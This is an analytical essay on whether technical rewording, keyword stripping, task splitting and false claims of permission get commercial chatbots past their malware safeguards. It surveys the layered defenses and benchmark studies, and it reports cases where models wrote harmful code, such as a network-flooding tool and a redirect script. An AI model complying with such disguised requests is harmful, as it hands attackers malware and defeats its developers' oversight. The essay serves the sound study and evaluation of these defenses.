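# Whether rewording a request in technical terms defeats commercial chatbots' safeguards against malware

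## How chatbots screen requests for code

Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write computer programs on request, but their developers train the models to refuse requests for malware. A direct request for a virus makes its purpose clear. However, most of the code in malware also appears in ordinary software, including code that lists files, opens network connections or encrypts data. Someone who wants malware can therefore request it as a routine programming task without saying what the program is for. How often this works depends on the chatbot's safeguards and on what one counts as a useful answer.

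### Malware and dual-use code

Malware is software made to act against the interests of a computer's owner or user, without their consent. An often-repeated definition in the official glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as software intended to perform an unauthorized process that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Several other definitions there add that the program usually arrives covertly. These definitions depend mostly on intent and authorization, neither of which is a property of the code. The essay *What is Malware?* concludes that whether a program counts as malware depends less on its capabilities than on how an attacker uses it.

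A backup program shows the difficulty. It goes through a person's folders, reads each file, encrypts it and stores the result. Ransomware, the malware that criminals use for extortion, also goes through the folders, reads each file and encrypts it. The owner of the computer agreed to the backup program and holds the key that makes the files readable again. The owner never agreed to the ransomware, and the criminal holds the key and offers to sell it. Consent and possession of the key separate the two programs, and a person who read only the routine that encrypts a file would find neither. (A backup normally leaves the original files in place, but disk-encryption tools do not, and they are lawful too.)

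A request for code that encrypts files is dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both lawful and criminal purposes. The purpose becomes clearer when the request covers more of the finished program. For example, ransomware needs a ransom demand and a backup tool does not.

Anthropic considers all security capabilities dual use and sorts them by how much more they help attackers than defenders. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the company published four categories that its automated filters are meant to tell apart.

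| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware; encryption for extortion; hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system); writing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a way in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
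| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, system administration, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The table makes the categories look more distinct than they are. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the top row, but it prohibits them because they appear so often in real attacks. For the second row, the company writes that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. No row lists file encryption by itself, only encryption for extortion, so a filter needs information beyond the encryption routine to determine its purpose.

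### One request on its way through a service

Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts every file in a set of folders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists the layers of safeguards that could apply: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline threat detection and disruption.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal, which companies instill through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some responses over others. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, explains that companies typically show the system thousands of requests that it should not answer, from which it learns to recognize others. The model bases its decision on the current message, earlier messages, any attached files and the standing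 instructions of whoever runs the service. It cannot check who is typing. OpenAI has partly worked around that limit. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the model, accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a stricter version of the model's behavior, which refuses most of the dual-use security work that the standard version allows.

The next layer is a set of classifiers, which are separate models that label a request, an answer or a whole conversation as allowed or not. OpenAI runs two tiers of them over all Astra conversations. The first tier is fast and checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or, in a parallel system, biology and chemistry. Flagged content goes to a slower model that reasons about where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Under this design, a request that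 every first-tier classifier treats as ordinary programming never reaches the slower model, which is one reason its wording might still matter at this layer.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which track numerical patterns inside the model while it writes an answer. When those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check examines it, then either resumes or stops the answer. According to an OpenAI help page, the user may see a notice about additional safety checks and then the message "This content can't be shown".

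Companies have options besides blocking a request. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate malware, Anthropic can add instructions during the conversation to the model's system prompt, the standing text that steers its behavior. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described a third option, sending high-risk traffic from its coding agent Codex to an older model with weaker security skills.

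OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations. It says that if its systems flag many recent requests as potentially risky, every request from that account can face extra checks for a time, including requests unrelated to security, and that activity in Codex can count against the same user in ChatGPT. This monitoring exists largely because of task splitting, the division of a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. An account's history can reveal steps split across sessions, but it reveals much less about a second account in another name, and nothing about the use of a rival company's chatbot or what the user does with code after copying it elsewhere.

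OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one. It may then add monitoring, restrict the model's security capabilities or, as a last resort, suspend or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organization that builds products on the company's models can temporarily lose access over suspicious traffic if it has not given each end user a separate identifier. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Anthropic had detected and blocked hackers who tried to get Claude to write or fix malicious code and to get round its safeguards by repeated prompting. The report relies on Anthropic's own account, and the attempts the company caught do not indicate how many it missed.

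Verified access gives fuller help to users whose identity or profession the company has checked, because the check supplies some of the context that the text of a request lacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of verified access since October 2026. For users without it, classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. An earlier version of the program, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, blocked ransomware code even for approved professionals.

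An Anthropic spokesperson told the Times, in the article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Checking that claim requires testing all the layers together. The claim also affects how to interpret tests of the model alone, which are common because they are simpler to run. OpenAI notes that its published refusal scores for Astra on hostile prompts exclude the classifiers it uses in production and so measure only one of several layers.

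### Words, purpose or harm

Each of these layers needs some basis for saying no, and there are three to choose from.

Keyword filtering blocks requests that contain certain words. A filter that blocks "ransomware" stops a criminal who types the word, as well as a teacher preparing a lesson on it, but lets through anyone who describes the same program without naming it. Keyword filtering is predictable and takes little computing power, but nobody defends it as sufficient. A model trained on examples of forbidden requests may accidentally learn to filter in a similar way if those examples share a vocabulary.

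Intent-based filtering screens requests by their presumed purpose. OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, consider this approach strong against openly malicious prompts but brittle when the user obscures the intent. They also think a yes-or-no boundary is especially unsuited to dual-use fields such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question could come from someone planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives.

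Under output-based rules, what a model may provide depends on the harm the answer could do, regardless of who asks. The model may explain a subject at a high level but withhold detail that would help an attacker. In the running example, it can supply a textbook routine for encrypting one file without guessing at the user's motives, because a standard programming library already offers a criminal the same thing. It would still refuse to write a complete extortion program, even for a self-described researcher. Anthropic applies similar logic to software flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow much of the rest. The weakness of output-based rules is that a model applying them to one answer at a time can supply every piece of a program that it would refuse to write as a whole.

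Deployed services mix all three. OpenAI tells users on a help page that rewording a request does not change whether its rules allow it. On the same page, it advises users whose permitted request was blocked to try a narrower request aimed at a defensive outcome, so it evidently expects rewording to affect what its automated systems do.

### Reframed requests and other jailbreaks

A reframed request presents a harmful goal as an ordinary technical or professional task. It is a type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Better-known types include role-play, which asks the model to answer as a character or inside a story, and encoded text, which disguises revealing words with a cipher or similar method. Another type is the machine-generated attack string, produced by a program that searches for character sequences that make a model comply. These strings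 often look like gibberish to people. A filter can look for odd fiction, ciphers or gibberish, but a reframed request has little that stands out.

A well-made reframed request contains nothing odd and may match, word for word, what an honest programmer would type. In that case it is also a dual-use request, and only the asker's goal makes it a reframed one. This makes the term awkward to use in experiments, because researchers who write their own test prompts know the goal, while the model has only the text. Reframing also combines easily with task splitting, since a small part of a program is easier to pass off as routine work than the whole. If a study uses both at once, its results can't show which of them got the chatbot to answer.

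### The first demonstrations, 2022–2023

Both techniques appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation*, a 2023 study by the security company Trend Micro, reports that malicious code was extremely easy to obtain at launch and that OpenAI then tightened its filters. Early in 2023 another security firm, CyberArk, showed that ChatGPT could still produce malware in breach of its policies. Trend Micro's researchers got round the filters of GPT-3.5, the version then free to use, by asking for individual functions. Every snippet needed changes before it would run properly, ranging from a renamed file path to corrections in the logic. Errors appeared in 43% of the snippets, while 42% did everything the researchers had asked and a further 10% did part of it. Code for surveying a computer succeeded 77% of the time, and code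 for evading defenses 20%. Trend Micro concluded that the model could not yet automate malware creation without substantial human supervision. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and most of the layers described above did not exist in 2023. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. The early demonstrations showed that wording and division of the task could matter, but they are weak evidence of how far either technique would get someone now.

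### What counts as getting through

The success rate in Trend Micro's tests also depends on how evasion is defined. If it means getting any answer, every snippet the researchers received was a success. If it means getting a harmful answer, someone has to judge whether each snippet would advance an attack, and the 42% that did what the researchers wanted is a rough upper limit. If it means getting working malware, produced automatically and ready to use, the tests produced none.

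Published studies fall at different points in this range, mostly near the lenient end. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It treats all other responses alike, including useless code and general advice on backups. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output, as judged by the study's own rule, which may be anything from a keyword check to running the program on an isolated machine. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same model even if its responses were identical.

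Anthropic has proposed an even stricter measure in a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. The scale starts with uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. If there is no uplift, the scoring stops. Otherwise, the scale also considers how many different tasks a technique unlocks, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would rank as severe, assuming no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak with the same output would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. By that standard, a chatbot that provides malware code already available to anyone gives the attacker almost no uplift, even though it breaks its developer's rules.

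## Three views of what the safeguards achieve

Many critics hold that refusals depend on how a request sounds, so rewording it defeats them. They would count a prohibited answer as a failed safeguard even if it didn't make the attacker any more capable. The developers reply that safeguards only have to make misuse slow, expensive and likely to attract attention. A third view is that a request often doesn't show the user's purpose, so developers should limit harmful detail in answers and check who is asking. One can hold more than one of these views, and OpenAI has published support for all three.

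### Refusals react to wording

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, examine the collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. They find that these collections rely heavily on "triggering cues", meaning words and phrases with openly sinister connotations. A typical request might name the crime it is for, or mention not getting caught. Real criminals have good reason to avoid such language, and Golchin and Wetter think even minimally skilled ones rarely use it. When they removed the cues but kept the malicious purpose, models that had looked reasonably safe, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, gave harmful answers to most of the requests.

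Golchin and Wetter also report evidence that similar cues affect internal safety evaluations and the training that teaches models to refuse. If so, a company could train and test a model on this same vocabulary and get a reassuring score. The collections cover many crimes besides malware, so the finding concerns refusals in general.

Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 from different evidence, the prompt logs that attackers had left on computers: "Guardrails are not functioning as expected." Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, regardless of which company had made it. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. A common objection to laboratory tests is that researchers may be more inventive than ordinary criminals, but this doesn't apply to the logs because they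 record attackers' own prompts. However, the logs come only from people careless enough to leave them behind, and in several of them the model did push back.

The logs support the critics' conclusion more strongly than they support the critics' explanation for it. A false claim of permission adds a statement the model can't check, but it doesn't disguise the wording of the request. Talos describes deliberately neutral phrasing in only one case, an automated attack toolkit called Hephaestus.

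Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the broadest version of the argument in the New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted in May 2026. He said of guardrails in general, "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." Fredrikson also runs Gray Swan AI, a startup that helps companies secure AI. The article's main example was a study in which researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, called poetry "just one example" of the ways to restyle a prompt. Technical wording is less conspicuous than verse, but both change a request's style and keep its goal, so a model that had learned to recognize the goal should refuse both.

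Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI gave o3, a model the company had trained by the older refusal method, two differently worded requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered one and refused the other, which was phrased slightly more suspiciously. The researchers chose this single pair to illustrate a problem they then set out to fix, so it can't show how often wording decides the outcome.

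### Safeguards raise the cost of misuse

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all users until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. The company aims to make successful ones "very costly and high-effort to produce", with further layers of defense behind the classifiers in case one works.

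The argument depends on most jailbreaks being narrow. If a technique unlocks only one behavior, an attacker with a multi-step plan needs another technique for the next step. A minor jailbreak may also unlock only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

Anthropic put Amazon's discovery in this minor category because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence about rewordings nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in calling the bypass minor, although it says government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

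People who misuse a chatbot also risk being detected and banned. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. This is consistent with stronger safeguards deterring criminals, but there was also less opportunity to misuse these models, because Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months and Anthropic limited Mythos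 5 to selected partners.

Detection can also come too late. In one of the logs Talos recovered, the model objected to a user's plans to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had built the basic tool.

OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on malicious use that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not get new offensive abilities from its models. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though not all of them were involved in hacking. OpenAI's assessment predates Astra and may no longer hold for the strongest models.

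In one of OpenAI's investigations, a user with apparent links to Russian-speaking criminal groups asked ChatGPT directly for malicious content, and the model refused. The user then asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code". This approach takes more work, because someone using it has to know which parts the program needs, fit them together and find the faults. Critics can cite the same case, since the user found a way to keep using the model.

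How much a safeguard hinders an attacker depends on what other models the attacker can use. Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that kept objecting and switch to an uncensored one, which did the work. People can also strip the safeguards from models whose developers let anyone modify them. "Now you can just do it from your phone", Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told the Times in the article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted. A commercial safeguard therefore deprives such an attacker of roughly the difference in ability between the restricted model and the best unrestricted one. That difference may be small for routine malware. It is larger for tasks that only the newest models can do, which helps explain why Anthropic describes the ultimate goal of its classifiers as preventing "uniquely dangerous behaviors".

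### The text does not contain the purpose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the software or to break into a system that runs it, and would type the same words in either case. Training can't teach a model to identify a purpose that the text doesn't reveal, so a developer that relies on the text alone must either refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

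One remedy is to judge the answer. Under OpenAI's earlier policy, a model refused anything that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues describe a newer threshold, "meaningful facilitation", which depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not with targeted help. It should still refuse users who reveal harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, even when they ask for information that the policy would otherwise allow.

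The other remedy is to learn more about the user. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on who the user is, what evidence of trustworthiness exists and how much access they have. OpenAI doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still decides who gets its more permissive models, and it addresses that tension by relying on objective criteria such as identity checks. A check that confirms a person's job can't show what that person will do with a particular answer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its program for vetted security professionals, says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

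Security researchers have a tradition of open discussion, which shapes how they view limits on chatbots' answers. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that sharing vulnerabilities and attack techniques is fundamental to making systems safer. They distinguish executable code, "a ready-to-run weapon", from security knowledge, which an attacker must still apply. They think refusal policies that block both risk undermining education, research and defensive work. Anthropic cites the same tradition when it explains why it lets Fable 5 look for some vulnerabilities. Security professionals have long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

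This boundary between requests for programs and requests for explanations differs from OpenAI's. Step-by-step troubleshooting advice could amount to meaningful facilitation without including any code, while the textbook routine for encrypting one file is code but gives a criminal no added capability. The boundary also leaves open what a program is for, which is what makes a reworded request difficult to judge.

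### Where the views agree

Nobody quoted here claims that safeguards are unbreakable, and the critics don't claim that refusals do nothing. Golchin and Wetter, who are outside critics, found that models refused nearly all of the openly worded requests in some collections. They agree with Yuan and colleagues, whose paper comes from a developer, on where refusals work and where they become unreliable.

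Some sources agree that the same answer helps some users more than others. Talos found that what attackers achieved with AI depended largely on their existing skill. Novices produced projects that technically worked but had limited functions, and they struggled to improve them. Anthropic's draft scale likewise distinguishes jailbreaks that help experts from those that help only novices. However, Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that "orchestration", roughly how well someone coordinates AI tools, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If so, poor programming skills may limit attackers less than they used to.

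### Four questions that divide them

**Do refusals follow wording or purpose?** If a model refuses less often after a request is reworded, it may have been reacting to the suspicious words, or the rewording may have removed the only evidence of purpose. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need reworded requests whose harmful goal is still obvious to a human reader. If the model answers those, it was probably relying on the words. If human readers can't identify the goal either, the result is better evidence of the limits of text than of a flaw in the model. Researchers can also test harmless requests that contain alarming words, which a model that understood purpose would answer.

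**Does an answer yield working malware?** Critics and developers often disagree about this even when looking at the same answer. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity and other sensitive topics out of Fable 5, its developer told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. The second condition is reasonable, but deciding what counts as meaningful takes a lot of judgment, and here the company was judging its own product. Running the code and measuring how much it helps an attacker would provide better evidence than either side's description.

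Anthropic's claim that bypassing one layer doesn't bypass the others is most plausible when the layers use different information. The chatbot and a classifier may both let through the same innocent-looking request, whereas an account's history or a verified identity gives the developer additional information. The logs that Talos studied came from applications such as Claude Code and Codex, so whatever protections those services had at the time were presumably active. But a log on an attacker's computer may end before the company reviews the account.

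Strict safeguards can block defenders' legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had dual-use questions refused, and that the company designed a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to reduce "unnecessary friction". Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a similar block in Claude Code, then approval for dual-use work a few days after registering for verified access. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

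Whether such burdens are justified depends on the answers to the other questions. A few days' wait may be reasonable if strict filters stop serious attacks. But if the filters mostly catch people who describe their work plainly, they hold up defenders while criminals rephrase their requests. The Times article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review describes a case where defenders and criminals are hard to tell apart. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a network for users who said they were testing its defenses. Anthropic had left the loophole open weeks after LayerX reported it, and closing it could also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

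## Do refusals follow the wording or the purpose of a request?

In tests by several groups of researchers, models usually refused less often when a request used less alarming language, and in some tests the drop was large. It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from wording alone. The most direct way to measure that is to change the wording and keep the purpose fixed, but most of the studies either compared requests for different programs or made the program's purpose less clear in the reworded version.

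### What a fair comparison needs

A human reader must still be able to recognize the harmful goal of a reworded request. For example, a request for ransomware could avoid that word but say that the program will lock other people's files until they pay. A request for only the encryption routine would not qualify, partly because it asks for a much smaller piece of software.

A test of rewording should include each request in both its original and reworded forms, because models refuse some kinds of malware much more often than others. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models refused about 71% of disguised requests for denial-of-service programs, which overload a website or network until it stops working, but only 38% of disguised requests for programs that steal information. If the reworded half of a test contained more requests for programs that steal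 information, refusals would drop even if wording had no effect.

If a model refuses only the openly worded version in b of n matched pairs, and only the reworded version in c of them, rewording lowers its refusal rate by (b − c)/n. Pairs in which it refuses both versions or neither don't affect b − c. In a test of 100 pairs where b is 30 and c is 5, the rate falls by 25 percentage points, but the five contrary cases suggest that some of the change may be chance. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the identical request a minute later. Repeating every prompt several times would show how often that happens.

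### Different requests, sorted by vocabulary

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), an early test much larger than the o3 example, gave 11 models 473 prompts that asked for malicious code, but it had no pairs of this kind. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several small models that anyone can download, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the models refused 28.71% of the prompts. They refused 40.36% of prompts that described the program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing malicious code and asked for more work on it.

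To write the prompts, the researchers collected 392 repositories of malware and related code from GitHub. They had GPT-3.5 summarize what the code did, corrected the summaries by hand and turned them into requests. They then compiled 83 malicious keywords, including kinds of malware, such as "virus", and actions, such as "destroy". Of the 182 requests they wrote, 80 contained at least one keyword and 102 contained none. They made a further set by taking requests without keywords and adding jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts meant to make a model ignore its rules.

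| Type of prompt | Prompts | Mean refusal rate, 11 models | Refusal rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request with malicious keywords | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| Written request without keywords | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| Request without keywords, plus a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Completing existing malicious code | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Translating malicious code into another programming language | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |

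All 11 models refused requests without keywords less often than requests with them, and the mean refusal rate was less than half as high. Three models refused fewer than a quarter of requests even when they contained keywords. Among the other eight, the mean fell from 78% with keywords to 37% without. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, because with samples of this size it would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15 points for a single model, and GPT-4's gap was 40.

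Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing malicious keywords with descriptions of what the program does makes requests harder for models to resist. Their design supports a weaker claim, because they sorted existing requests by vocabulary instead of writing each one twice. They also kept only one description of each malicious function, so the two sets contain requests for different programs. The agreement among the 11 models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them received the same two sets. If the requests without keywords described milder programs, every model would have had reason to refuse them less often.

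Comparing two related models is more informative. CodeLlama-13B is built on Llama 2, with extra training on code. Llama-2-13B refused 88.75% of the requests with keywords and 69.61% of those without, while CodeLlama-13B refused 78.75% and 18.63%. The refusal rate was therefore 19 points lower without keywords for Llama-2-13B and 60 points lower for CodeLlama-13B. If the requests without keywords were simply milder, one would expect similar drops in both models. Something in CodeLlama's training seems to have preserved most refusals of openly labeled malware while removing most refusals of malware described by its function. This is roughly what one would expect if CodeLlama's refusals depended heavily on particular words.

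Chen and colleagues also give one pair of requests that have the same purpose but different wording. Both ask for a program to flood a network with traffic. The first names the attack, and the second describes its effect on the target, which a reader would still recognize as hostile. GPT-3.5 refused the first request and answered the second. GPT-4 refused both, and Llama 2 answered the first. Like the two questions about pyrotechnics that o3 treated differently, this pair illustrates how a refusal can depend on wording but does not show how common that is.

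*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) also compares open and disguised requests, though for a different kind of harm. It covers code interpreters, which run a chatbot's programs on its provider's computers. Using the CIRCLE benchmark, Chua tested whether seven commercial models from OpenAI and Google would run tasks that use up processor time, memory or disk space. Of the 1,260 prompts, he classed 60 as explicitly malicious and the other 1,200 as plausibly benign. The plausibly benign prompts pair each of 60 further tasks with each of 20 ordinary-sounding work reasons.

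*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, reports that the two versions were meant to test whether refusals follow a request's intent or its wording. It reports that the indirect wording substantially weakened refusal across the board. Chua reaches a similar conclusion, but his comparison is too weak to establish it.

As in RMCBench, the two versions contain different tasks. Chua's sample of an explicitly malicious prompt is also not openly malicious. It asks the model to repeat a harmless data conversion for a couple of minutes and count the repetitions, and many readers would see nothing wrong with it. If the other explicit prompts resemble this one, the benchmark mostly compares two kinds of ordinary-looking request.

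The models also refused few prompts, which left few refusals for rewording to remove. Across both versions, refusal rates ran from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4.1 refused about six of 1,260 prompts, so even if all six were explicit prompts, it refused only a tenth of the explicit prompts. Chua's statistical test shows that behavior differed between the versions, but it covers six possible outcomes at once, including asking a question and running out of time. His example of the difference concerns completed tasks and timeouts, not refusals, and its figures match the totals for a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

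Refusal rates were low, but the models did not carry out all the remaining requests. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, asked for clarification on 37.1% of the prompts. Although o4-mini refused most often, it also completed the most tasks, 70.2%.

CIRCLE tests prompts aimed at exhausting the resources of the provider's own machines, not requests for malware to use against others. Chua kept the prompts within the interpreters' normal limits so that they would do no real damage. A developer might reasonably prefer a time limit to a refusal for such prompts, and Google's interpreter already stops after 30 seconds. The benchmark therefore adds little to what RMCBench shows about malware.

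### The same requests in different words

Li and colleagues came closer to keeping the purpose constant by testing models on each request before and after altering it. For their benchmark, MalwareBench, experts wrote 320 requirements for malicious programs. The researchers then altered each requirement with 11 known jailbreak methods, producing 3,520 prompts, and tested 29 models. They report in their summary that the mean refusal rate fell from 60.93% to 39.92% with the altered prompts.

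The detailed results support a drop of about 8 points, not 21. The mean was 61.12% for the original requirements and 49.65% for the altered ones, but the first figure covers only 12 models while the second covers all 29. For the 12 models in both sets of results, the mean fell from 61.12% to 53.48%.

Even that figure depends on which AI model judged the responses. Three judges sorted them into refusals and answers, and the mean refusal rate for the same altered prompts ranged from 40.68% to 63.20% depending on the judge, a wider spread than the effect under study. GPT-4o matched human experts' decisions about refusals most often, about 90% of the time. By its count, the 12 models refused 48.83% of the altered prompts, which would make the drop 12 points. Li and colleagues don't state which judge scored the original requirements.

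An average over 11 jailbreak methods also combines very different changes, such as encoding the request, putting it inside a story or translating it into a little-used language. Only one method, which replaces the most openly malicious words with harmless ones, comes close to a pure change of wording. It produced the lowest refusal rate of the 11, a mean of 31.92% across the 29 models. The table gives results for six of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested both ways, and the mean for all 12.

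| Model | Original requirements | Harmless wording | All 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.3% | 52.9% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 89.7% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| Mistral Large | 32.2% | 17.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 20.4% | 40.0% |
| Mean of 12 models | 61.1% | 34.1% | 53.5% |

All 12 models refused less often when the wording was harmless, and their mean refusal rate fell by 27 points. Both wordings expressed the same 320 requirements, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of RMCBench. The uncertainty about judges still applies, but another judge would have to classify the responses very differently to remove a difference this large in every model.

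Li and colleagues' comparison of original and reworded requests doesn't completely separate wording from purpose. In their printed example, the original asks for a script that redirects people to malicious websites. The reworded version no longer mentions that the websites are malicious, and a network administrator could plausibly send it. OpenAI's o1 answered the reworded version with a detailed script. Critics could call that a failed safeguard, but others could argue that the text no longer contained the purpose.

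Li and colleagues do not report checking whether human readers could still recognize the harmful goal after rewording. Some of the 320 requirements may have lost their only evidence of bad intent, as the printed example did, while others may still describe plainly harmful programs in calmer language. The 27-point drop includes both kinds, so it is probably best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of vocabulary alone for these models and requirements.

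The models still refused about a third of the reworded requirements, and o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about half, so these models' refusals didn't depend entirely on the most alarming words. Rewording removed about a quarter of o1's refusals and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's, although both models work through a problem in writing before they answer. How much a model's refusals depend on wording seems to vary with how developers train it.

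Golchin and Wetter found the largest effect. Removing alarming wording raised the mean attack success rate across 10 models from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. An AI judge counted an answer as a success only if it considered the answer both unsafe and practical, which is a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal. They also aimed to preserve the malicious intent of each request, so their comparison is closer to an ideal test of wording than one between unrelated prompts. However, they changed more than individual words, so the result can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

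AdvBench mostly covers subjects other than malware, including identity theft, insider trading and suicide. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of its entries were nearly identical to at least one other, so the averages count some harmful goals many times. Their result therefore gives limited guidance on how often a model would write malware in response to a reworded request. The effect was considerably smaller in MalwareBench, which does concern malware.

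### Disguises that increase refusals

Changing a request's wording can also make a model more likely to refuse. In MalwareBench, o1 refused 70.31% of the original requests and 77.29% of the altered ones, the highest rate of any model on altered prompts. Llama 3.3 70B also refused more often after alteration. This is partly because one of the methods encodes requests in a cipher. The 12 models with results for both versions refused about 80% of the encoded prompts, compared with 61% of the originals, and o1 refused 98% of the encoded prompts.

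The jailbreak templates in RMCBench had similarly mixed effects. Adding one to a request without keywords reduced GPT-3.5's refusal rate from 22.55% to 4%, but increased GPT-4's from 35.29% to 56%. Six of the 11 models refused more often with a template. Chen and colleagues think the templates worked best on GPT-3.5 because the people who wrote them mostly designed them for that model. This comparison is better controlled than the one between requests with and without keywords. The researchers attached the templates to requests drawn at random from the same 102, so the programs requested were roughly the same with and without a template.

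Both benchmarks kept the harmful goal the same while changing the surrounding text, and refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others. If refusals depended only on the goal, the rates would have stayed about the same. But a disguise can be evidence of purpose. People with an honest programming task rarely encode their requests or tell the model to ignore its rules, so refusing more of these prompts is sensible and not just a reaction to odd style.

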